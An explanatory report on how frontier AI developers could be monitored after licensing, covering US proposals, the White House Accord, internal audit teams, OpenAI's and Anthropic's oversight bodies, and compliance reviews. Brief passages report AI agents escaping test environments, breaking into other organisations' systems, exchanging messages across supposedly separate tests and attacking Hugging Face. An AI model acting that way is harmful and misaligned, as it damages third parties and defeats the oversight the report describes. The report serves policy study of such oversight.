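# Independent monitoring of frontier AI developers after licensing: compliance committees, auditors and embedded evaluators

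## What a licence is and what must be monitored after it is granted

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models might help someone build a biological weapon, or break into computer systems without anyone having asked them to. For several years, researchers and legislators have therefore proposed treating these companies somewhat like banks, drug makers or aircraft manufacturers, which would mean requiring a licence, or government permission with conditions attached. Someone must then monitor the company, which means checking, for as long as the licence lasts, that it keeps those conditions. Monitors might include company directors, internal audit teams, outside auditors, researchers who work inside the company for a while, and officials appointed by a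 regulator or court.

Frontier AI models need more monitoring than most licensed products because the models and their uses can change substantially within months of a licence being granted. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools, or use it internally months before releasing it to the public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on the subject, pointed out that the risk of a released model can change as people learn more about it or find ways to enhance it, and called for developers to repeat their risk assessments when that happens.

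### Licence, registration, approval, promise

Politicians and journalists use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what a monitor can achieve.

- A licence is prior government permission to develop or deploy models. It can carry conditions, and the government can suspend or withdraw it.
- Registration is a duty to file information before operating. The government does not judge whether the company is fit to operate.
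- Approval of a single model is a decision about one product. The next model needs its own decision.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal duty behind it.

Suppose a developer has declared that only its security team may copy the weights of its new model. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) In June an engineer copies them to a laptop and takes it home.

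If the company holds a licence with this rule as a condition, it has breached the licence and the regulator can suspend it. The company must then stop all the licensed activity, including work on models that had nothing to do with the laptop. If the company has only registered, it never needed permission, so the regulator has none to withdraw and can act only if the filing was false or a separate law covers security. If the government approved only that model, the approval may lapse, depending on its terms, but the company can go on selling its other models. If the rule was a voluntary promise, breaking it mostly damages the company's reputation.

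Under every one of these arrangements nothing happens until someone finds out about the laptop.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In their white paper, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities and think tanks, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is released. Capabilities also spread quickly, so safeguards at one company may not help for long. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and some mechanism to make companies comply.

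Anderljung and colleagues included licensing under the last of these, but only as an option. One version would give a supervisory authority the power to identify and punish violations. A stronger one would license the deployment of frontier models "and potentially the development". If only deployment needed a licence, a company could still train a model without permission, and perhaps use it in-house, depending on how the law defines deployment. A development licence would cover the training run too. They left the choice open, warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly, and conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into a regulation.

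US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further in a framework dated 7 September 2023. Their proposal, which never became law, would have had an independent oversight body license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most detailed scheme of the period. Under what it calls approval regulation, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The scheme is modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft.

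1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than some large amount of computation applies for a Training Authorization. The application covers the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how capabilities will progress, and agreed safety and security measures, which the regulator verifies.
2. While training runs under monitoring, the regulator writes a list of requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one.
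3. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of legal use, plus instructions for continued safety.

In the terms used above, this is approval of a single model, though it starts unusually early. It also depends on monitoring more than its name suggests. The first of the five challenges that *Certified Safe* names is non-compliance through unsanctioned deployment, where a developer uses a model before it is certified, for instance inside the company. The proposed remedy is to regulate from early development until well after release, with better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

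### Why license at all

The main argument for checking first is that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, which for some harms is too late. *Certified Safe* retells the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company shipped in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left. Nobody can collect copies of model weights from the internet in the same way, so the argument is, if anything, stronger for AI than it was for medicine.

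A second argument for licensing is that a developer knows far more about its model than any official does. The developer has to produce evidence to get a licence, whereas under ordinary law the government has to find that evidence itself. Because the government can suspend a licence, it also keeps this leverage after granting one. A one-off approval gives it only part of that leverage.

*Certified Safe* also cites aviation's record of two deaths in American commercial flying since 2010, at over ten million flights a year. This impressive record shows what licensing can do once engineers know how to test the product, but critics dispute whether anyone knows how to test a frontier model.

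Licensing could also protect large companies from new competitors, because paperwork costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google. Supporters reply that thresholds can spare smaller companies the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, reserves those duties for companies with large revenues and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, claims that this spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". The reply looks sound for now, since very few companies can afford to train at the frontier, but it may not remain so. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance, and a small company that built something dangerous cheaply would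 still fall below the threshold. *Certified Safe* lists the crudeness of computation thresholds among its unsolved problems.

Critics also fear that the big companies would end up writing the rules, and there is some evidence for this. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of approval regulation in 2023. Anthropic has since sent Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for a narrow set of near-term catastrophes. In August 2026 the White House met the leading AI companies to discuss how it would handle frontier models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the rules were not public and that smaller labs were unhappy.

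The main reply is that this last episode happened without any licensing law. Incumbents already have influence, and they have more of it where there are no binding rules. In a coalition letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations ask that the government, not the companies, set mandatory standards. Officials would then issue the standards, but they would still have to learn from developers what a sensible standard looks like.

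The objection about weak technical standards seems the most serious. A licence signals to the public that someone competent has judged the risk acceptable. If the tests are poor, it gives false comfort and may make people less careful. Advocates of licensing concede much of this. *Certified Safe* describes writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to show they are met as open challenges. Better evaluation techniques come first among its urgent recommendations.

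One reply is that regulators can begin by checking whether a company has a security team, ran the tests it promised and reported its incidents, even if they don't know how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may age better than detailed rules about how to build a model. Another reply is that a licensing regime can start weak and improve, as drug regulation did. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug and no power to verify that a drug worked, and Congress strengthened it in 1962. But that took 24 years and another disaster, and few people who worry about frontier AI think they have that long.

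### Where things stand in December 2026

No American law in force, federal or state, requires a frontier developer to hold a licence. No known foreign statute licenses frontier developers as such, although most of the published comparison covers the United States. *United States*, a lawyer's survey by Tam from late November 2026, describes federal safeguards as voluntary and the bills in Congress as proposals. California, New York and Illinois have gone further, with laws that regulate developers' conduct and disclosures. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks (their written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks) and to report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028.

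Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already wait for some kind of informal approval from Washington, but without a statute, that approval has no published conditions for a monitor to check.

The elections of 3 November changed the prospects for legislation more than its content. Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Several proposals have appeared or reappeared since.

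Only two of the current US proposals would license companies in the full sense. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need its authorization to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying them, and could lose the authorization, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department would also get complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The bill is in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it in January. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act borrows from bank charters. Companies worth $1 billion or more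 would need Congress itself to approve their right to operate, smaller ones would apply to a new authority, and every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) stresses that this is a framework and not an introduced bill. The framework also does not define "AI company", which is a large gap because the definition would determine who needs a charter.

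Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full-on licensing regime, but in the terms used above it is model approval, because each model needs its own permission. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

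Others want stronger oversight without a licence. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes independent testing and government authority to block models judged unsafe. California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended emergency shutdown orders and continuing oversight by independent evaluators. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet.

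The president dislikes federal legislation of any kind. According to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overcoming a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican representatives. In the near future, most monitoring of frontier developers will therefore probably happen without a licence that requires it.

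### Why the FRONTIER Act licenses the checkers

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Unusually, the bill would license the people who check AI companies and only register the companies themselves.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version sets out three tiers. A "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would keep a public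 registry. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. It must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal licence to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

Registration under this bill works like the registration in the laptop example. A company joins the list by filing, and no official decides whether it deserves to be there. It therefore cannot be removed for bad conduct, though it can face heavy fines, and in an emergency the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a particular model.

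*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a supporter of the bill's June forerunner, gives this reason why the government should not simply run the tests itself: "Because the tests don't exist yet." If nobody can say which tests a safe model must pass, the government cannot sensibly license developers for passing them. It can more plausibly judge whether a group of evaluators is competent and independent, and leave them to develop the methods. This arrangement also suits the sponsors, who want to avoid requiring approval before each new product is released.

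Licensing private verifiers is a reasonable response to weak standards, but it mostly shifts the problem to the verifiers, who lack good tests just as officials do. The bill depends on several private bodies, each with a federal licence to protect, developing those tests faster than one agency would. Trahan has since revised the text without Obernolte's formal support. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still relies on private verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards.

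### Six steps that every design shares

Monitoring follows the same steps whether the monitor is a board committee or a court appointee, and whether or not there is a licence. The laptop example shows what each step contributes.

1. A standard. Someone has to have written down that only the security team may copy the weights. Otherwise a monitor can only say that taking them home seems unwise. The standard may be the company's own safety framework or an outside measure of acceptable risk, and a company can satisfy its own framework while the framework is too lax.
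2. Access. The monitor needs the records of who copied what, and probably a conversation with the engineer. A monitor who sees only the written security policy will find it in perfect order.
3. A finding. Someone compares the facts with the standard and decides whether the company broke it and how badly.
4. A report. The finding has to reach a person with the power to act on it, such as a director, a regulator or the public.
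5. A response. The company recovers the laptop, closes the loophole, and somebody confirms that it did.
6. A sanction. If the company does nothing, something happens to it: a fine, a court order, a suspended licence.

Each step depends on those before it, so a design is about as strong as its weakest step. Total access achieves little without a standard, and an excellent report can be ignored. Licensing mostly strengthens the standard and the sanction, but it does not by itself ensure that the monitor sees the copying records.

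### The White House Accord

The largest American developers have accepted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It followed a series of incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

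The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control.

- Internal controls watch a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the chance that a model hacks into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
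- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, monitoring and detection from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company deals with identified problems.

The Accord is not law. The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The Associated Press still described it as voluntary on 4 December, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

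The Accord is strongest on the middle of the six steps, where it names people to make findings, receive them and see that repairs happen. Its standard is weak because it lists subjects of concern but does not say what level of risk would be too high. Access depends on what the company agrees with its auditor, and the Accord does not define who counts as independent. Reports go to the board, with no duty to publish them or send them to the government, and the Accord contains no sanctions.

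The White House's SI Force (short for "super intelligence", the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI) has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The Accord provides no penalty for a company that misses the deadline.

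## Committees and audit teams inside the company

Three of the four layers in the White House Accord are inside the company: the controls on the models, the team that checks those controls, and the board committee that receives the results. Banks and other regulated businesses have long divided the work in a similar way, usually with one more team in the middle.

- Operating teams train, test and run the models. They also run the safety controls, such as a rule that nobody may use a model until it has passed certain tests.
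- A risk or compliance team turns the company's safety framework into detailed rules, tracks whether the operating teams follow them, and can object to a decision. It works for management.
- Internal audit checks whether the controls work and whether the risk team is doing its job. It reports to the board and should not run any control itself, because it would then be auditing its own work.
- A board committee receives the audit reports and makes management repair what is wrong. In stronger designs it can also stop a release.

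This arrangement has many people checking one another because each group has its own reason to overlook problems. Operating teams want to finish the model, and a risk team that wrote a rule wants to believe the rule works.

### From an engineer to the board

Suppose a developer's framework requires every new model to pass a test of its hacking ability before staff may use it internally. An engineer notices that the coding assistant her team has relied on for three weeks is running on a new model that has no entry in the register of test results.

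1. She tells the team that runs internal tools, which takes the model offline and orders the test. It would be easy to stop here, since the problem looks fixed.
2. The risk team establishes from the logs that 400 people used the model and that it had internet access. The framework makes no exception for internal tools, so the team records a serious breach.
3. Internal audit asks why the control failed. The auditors discover that the software meant to block untested models checks a model's name but not its version, so an updated model gets through on its predecessor's result. They look at 20 other internal models and find two more without a test.
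4. The head of internal audit takes this to the board committee, along with management's promise to repair the software by the end of April. The committee can accept the date or insist that all three models stay off until then.
5. In May the auditors try to launch an untested model, confirm that the software blocks it, and tell the committee.

The forgotten test revealed a defective gate, which the committee would never have known about if the engineer's colleagues had quietly run the test and moved on.

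The finding can also be dropped or played down at any stage. The engineer may assume that somebody approved an exception, or her manager may not want to lose the tool. The risk team may answer to an executive who has promised customers a release date. A busy committee may see only the line "minor testing exception, closed" on a slide. An anonymous reporting channel lets the engineer bypass her manager, and a direct line to the board lets the auditors bypass the executive.

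Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, reconstructed the weeks before the attack from public sources. In May a team at OpenAI had noticed that agents from supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later the company resumed its hacking evaluations. There is no public account of whether anyone told the board committee before the attack.

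### Designing an internal audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such a team might work at an AI company. Its proposals are based on professional auditing standards and the experience of other industries, and are untested at a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance at these companies yet went beyond technical matters, such as model tests and security certificates, to check whether a company follows its own safety framework.

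In this design, as in the professional standards, internal audit reports directly to the board. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an annual audit plan for the board to approve. The team is separate from the product and safety teams, and its pay should not depend on models being released. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify who does this work, and internal audit is one option.

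Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit, and the missed test illustrates all of them. In a model-level audit, auditors would check whether the hacking test measures hacking ability; in a system-level audit, whether the software blocks untested models; and in a governance-level audit, who may grant an exception and whether the board finds out. Model-level work gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, needs scarce specialists and goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they may not reflect what is happening on the servers. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched until attackers used it.

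Gomez and colleagues expect system-level and governance-level audits to matter more over time. While models were weak, a developer could argue that its model was safe because it was incapable of serious harm. Once a model can do such harm, safety depends on who has access to it, what monitoring detects and who has the authority to refuse. These are closer to what auditors in other industries already examine.

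Deciding who should staff the audit team is harder. An in-house team can work behind the company's own security and learn how things are done, but outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself. The team also needs people who understand both auditing and machine learning. The obvious recruits are the company's own safety researchers, who would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had designed. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent. The British bank Monzo began with an outside firm in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. But an outside firm needs access to secrets that a frontier developer has good reason to guard, and it may hope to sell the company other services.

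Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in specialists as needed. The executive can see everything and decide how much to show each specialist. This seems the most practical option for now, but it means that specialists' conclusions rest partly on an insider's word. For example, when the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it relied mostly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

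How often to audit depends on how fast the subject changes. The usual practice in other industries is to review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would come round about once every three releases. They would keep the annual cycle for governance and add faster methods elsewhere:

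- quarterly follow-ups after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability
- unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks and give a narrower answer
- continuous auditing, in which software checks the controls all the time.

Continuous auditing looks like much the best way to catch the missed test. A script that compares the running models with the register of test results would have caught the coding assistant on its first day. But somebody has to audit the script, and more frequent human audits take time from the same safety staff who are supposed to be making the models safer.

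Internal auditors normally have a right to all the information they need. Some of it, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is harmless to share, but model weights could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions rather than refusing access. If auditors still cannot see the technical records, they should say that their assurance is limited and explain why. Interviews and incident records matter as much as documents, because only they reveal when people ignore the written procedure. Audits at Boeing after the 737 MAX accidents found people doing this.

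### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has the best-documented board committee of any frontier developer. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controls the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a mission stated in its charter) that builds the models. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in 2024, The Decoder reported four members: Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined in September 2026.

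The Safety Advisory Group sits between the engineers and the committee and resembles the risk team described above. Staff send the group reports on a model's capabilities and planned safeguards, and the group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Leadership decides, and can do so without the group. The board committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The committee owes its firmest powers to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because of their authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, and each attached conditions in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is in force, and disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Its main conditions on safety are these:

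- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission (that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity) and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.
- The committee can require extra precautions or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
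- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The power to override the thresholds is unusually valuable because a committee without it could only check that the company had followed its own framework, however lax.

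Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition, that two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, stay off the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was the only director who met this condition in early September 2026. OpenAI had added two directors that summer, but both sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Christiano then joined the nonprofit's board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, not a director, so his appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition. It probably satisfies California's too, although the memorandum asks for a "current" nonprofit director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025.

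Critics doubted from the start that these arrangements would matter. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since given some evidence to the contrary. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back. OpenAI has not published which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee, so it is unclear whether the two formal requests were serious interventions or short delays for missing paperwork.

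Even less is public about the committee's part in the 2026 pauses. In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, a model that was nearing the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain describes these as the company's decisions and mentions no role for the committee. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

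The committee also seems understaffed. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the memorandum obliges the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs. An internal audit team that reported to the committee would fill much of this gap. The memorandum does require an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but this would be a committee of the company's board, and the advocacy groups could not confirm that it exists.

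It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends. The memorandum mentions halting releases, but the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so its approval right may extend to internal use. OpenAI has not published the contract, however, so if the untested coding assistant were running at OpenAI, outsiders could not be sure whether the committee could switch it off.

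### Anthropic

Anthropic gives the central role to an executive. The most detailed outside description is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which examines version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3 in February 2026, so some of the duties below may have changed.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer made the final decision on whether to go ahead. They shared the decision and the reports with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board. Anthropic also consulted the trust before changing the policy. Stelling and colleagues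 found no other developer with a clear oversight body outside its board. The trust's main power is still its say over who becomes a director, because receiving reports gives it much less control than approving decisions would.

The officer approved training and deployment decisions, oversaw the policy's implementation and received anonymous reports of non-compliance. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job was to make risk decisions or to check them. It looks like both, so in the example of the missed test, the engineer might be reporting a model to the person who had approved its use. Anthropic partly anticipated this problem by promising a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised to protect people who made reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns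 in public.

Version 3 removed Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues compare this favourably with silent revisions elsewhere. Whatever its merits, the change leaves internal monitors and auditors with much less to check, because they no longer have a clear rule for when the company must pause.

### How the companies' commitments score

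Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and a firm commitment scores higher than a statement that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

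The results for the five leading developers show how uneven internal oversight was on paper:

| Company | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |

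OpenAI had a strong committee but had not promised an audit team to inform it. Anthropic had an executive with wide duties but no dedicated risk committee above that role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the highest scorer, Microsoft, got 50% for a general reference to its corporate audit procedures.

These scores rate written frameworks, so a company with excellent private practices but a vague framework would score badly, while one that ignored its detailed promises would score well. SaferAI also helped one of the 12 companies, the Emirati firm G42, write its framework, and G42 came second on governance. Still, low scores are harder to justify here than elsewhere, because a company that combined the best governance commitments of its peers would reach 75%, against a median of 20%. Other industries have had board risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

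Several frameworks became less specific during or after the scoring. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, and the third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". In 2025 xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may". OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and mostly covers models released outside the company. Breaching this narrower document can bring penalties under California's law. OpenAI's internal monitors therefore have one legally enforceable standard and an older, stricter one that depends largely on the company keeping its word.

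The Accord pushes in the opposite direction, but it is not yet clear what Google, Meta and xAI have set up in response. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded and their boards already have audit committees, so they could comply on paper by adding AI safety to an existing committee's duties. The National Law Review notes that the Accord does not specify how such a committee should work or how it must respond to a serious audit finding.

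### Shared incentives and better access

The usual objection to internal oversight is that insiders want what the company wants. Their salaries, shares and friendships depend on it, and an auditor who delays a flagship model will be unpopular with colleagues. Directors are less exposed to these pressures, but they rely on management for nearly everything they know about the company. At OpenAI, most directors also have duties to both the nonprofit and the company, whose interests can conflict.

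Defenders of internal monitoring answer that outsiders do not see enough. Auditors found the defective gate in the example because they could read access logs, interview staff and try to launch a model themselves. A visiting reviewer with a copy of the framework and two days of meetings would probably have missed it. Insiders are also present when something goes wrong.

The defenders are right about access, but the Hugging Face case suggests that access is not enough. OpenAI's staff had the evidence for about two months. They may have misjudged it for reasons unrelated to money, and an outsider might have made the same mistake. But a reviewer new to the evidence, or a rule that such findings go to the committee automatically, would have given the company another chance to catch it. Christiano (2026), who is now an insider himself, does not ask anyone to simply trust the committee. He wrote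 in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

Casino regulators in Nevada have tried to combine insiders' knowledge with a duty to people outside the company. Under its Regulation 5.045, the Nevada Gaming Commission can require a licensee to adopt a compliance review and reporting system, which large operators usually run through a compliance committee. The committee usually includes company people and at least one outsider who knows gaming law well, often a lawyer or former regulator. It vets business partners, reviews suspected violations and looks into anything else that might make the company unfit to hold its licence. A compliance plan, which the regulators approve, sets out what the company must report to the state's Gaming Control Board.

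This gives the insiders a better reason to speak up, since hiding a problem can put the licence at risk. It does not always work, and a compliance committee can do little about information that executives keep to themselves. In 2019 the Commission fined Wynn Resorts $20 million because executives knew of sexual misconduct allegations against the company's founder, Steve Wynn, and failed to investigate them. Wynn denies the allegations.

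Among frontier developers, OpenAI's agreement with California comes closest to the Nevada arrangement. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and directors from the nonprofit twice a year. But OpenAI has no licence to lose, and the agreement does not oblige the committee to report a particular breach. If the missed test happened at OpenAI, nothing in the agreement would clearly stop the committee from dealing with it privately.

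## Outside auditors and licensed verifiers

A board committee can deal with a serious breach in private. That is harder once an outside auditor has seen the breach, particularly if the auditor must report to a regulator. But how much an auditor finds depends on what it has to check, and "audit" can mean two quite different checks.

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test each new model with 100 requests for help with biological weapons, and allows the company to release the model if it refuses at least 80. The staff run the test exactly as written. The model refuses 85 requests, two managers sign the form, and the company releases the model.

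The company passes a compliance audit, which checks whether it followed its own framework. It badly fails an adequacy assessment, which checks whether the framework keeps the risk acceptably low. Fifteen dangerous answers in 100 is a lot when anybody can ask again, and a determined attacker may be more inventive than the staff who wrote the test.

Conversely, if a more careful developer promises outside biologists two weeks for testing but gives them only nine days, it fails the compliance audit even if its model is safe.

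Compliance audits are much easier than adequacy assessments because the company has already set the standard. An adequacy assessment requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable and then measure it, which nobody can yet do reliably for frontier models. But compliance audits on their own give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that changes "would" to "may" in its framework, as xAI did in places, can pass an audit more easily without becoming any safer.

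### How a compliance review would work

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine the easier check in detail in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They cover reviews that a developer commissions voluntarily, and reserve "audit" for more formal checks, often against legal duties. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission compliance reviews.

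The researchers compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accountancy firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), consultancies, law firms, security auditors, small firms that audit AI products, and AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research. Evaluation firms understand frontier models best but had never done a compliance review, while the Big Four do compliance work regularly but know little about frontier AI. The obvious solution is to combine them, for example by having an accountancy firm lead the review and hire an evaluation firm for the technical parts, although it may then be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. These assessments are the researchers' own judgements, and one of the 14 researchers came from METR, a potential reviewer.

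Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might see into four tiers:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who has responsibility on paper.
- Procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, shows that a procedure exists and leaves a trail.
- Operational evidence, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, shows what people do in practice.
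- Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the models and infrastructure.

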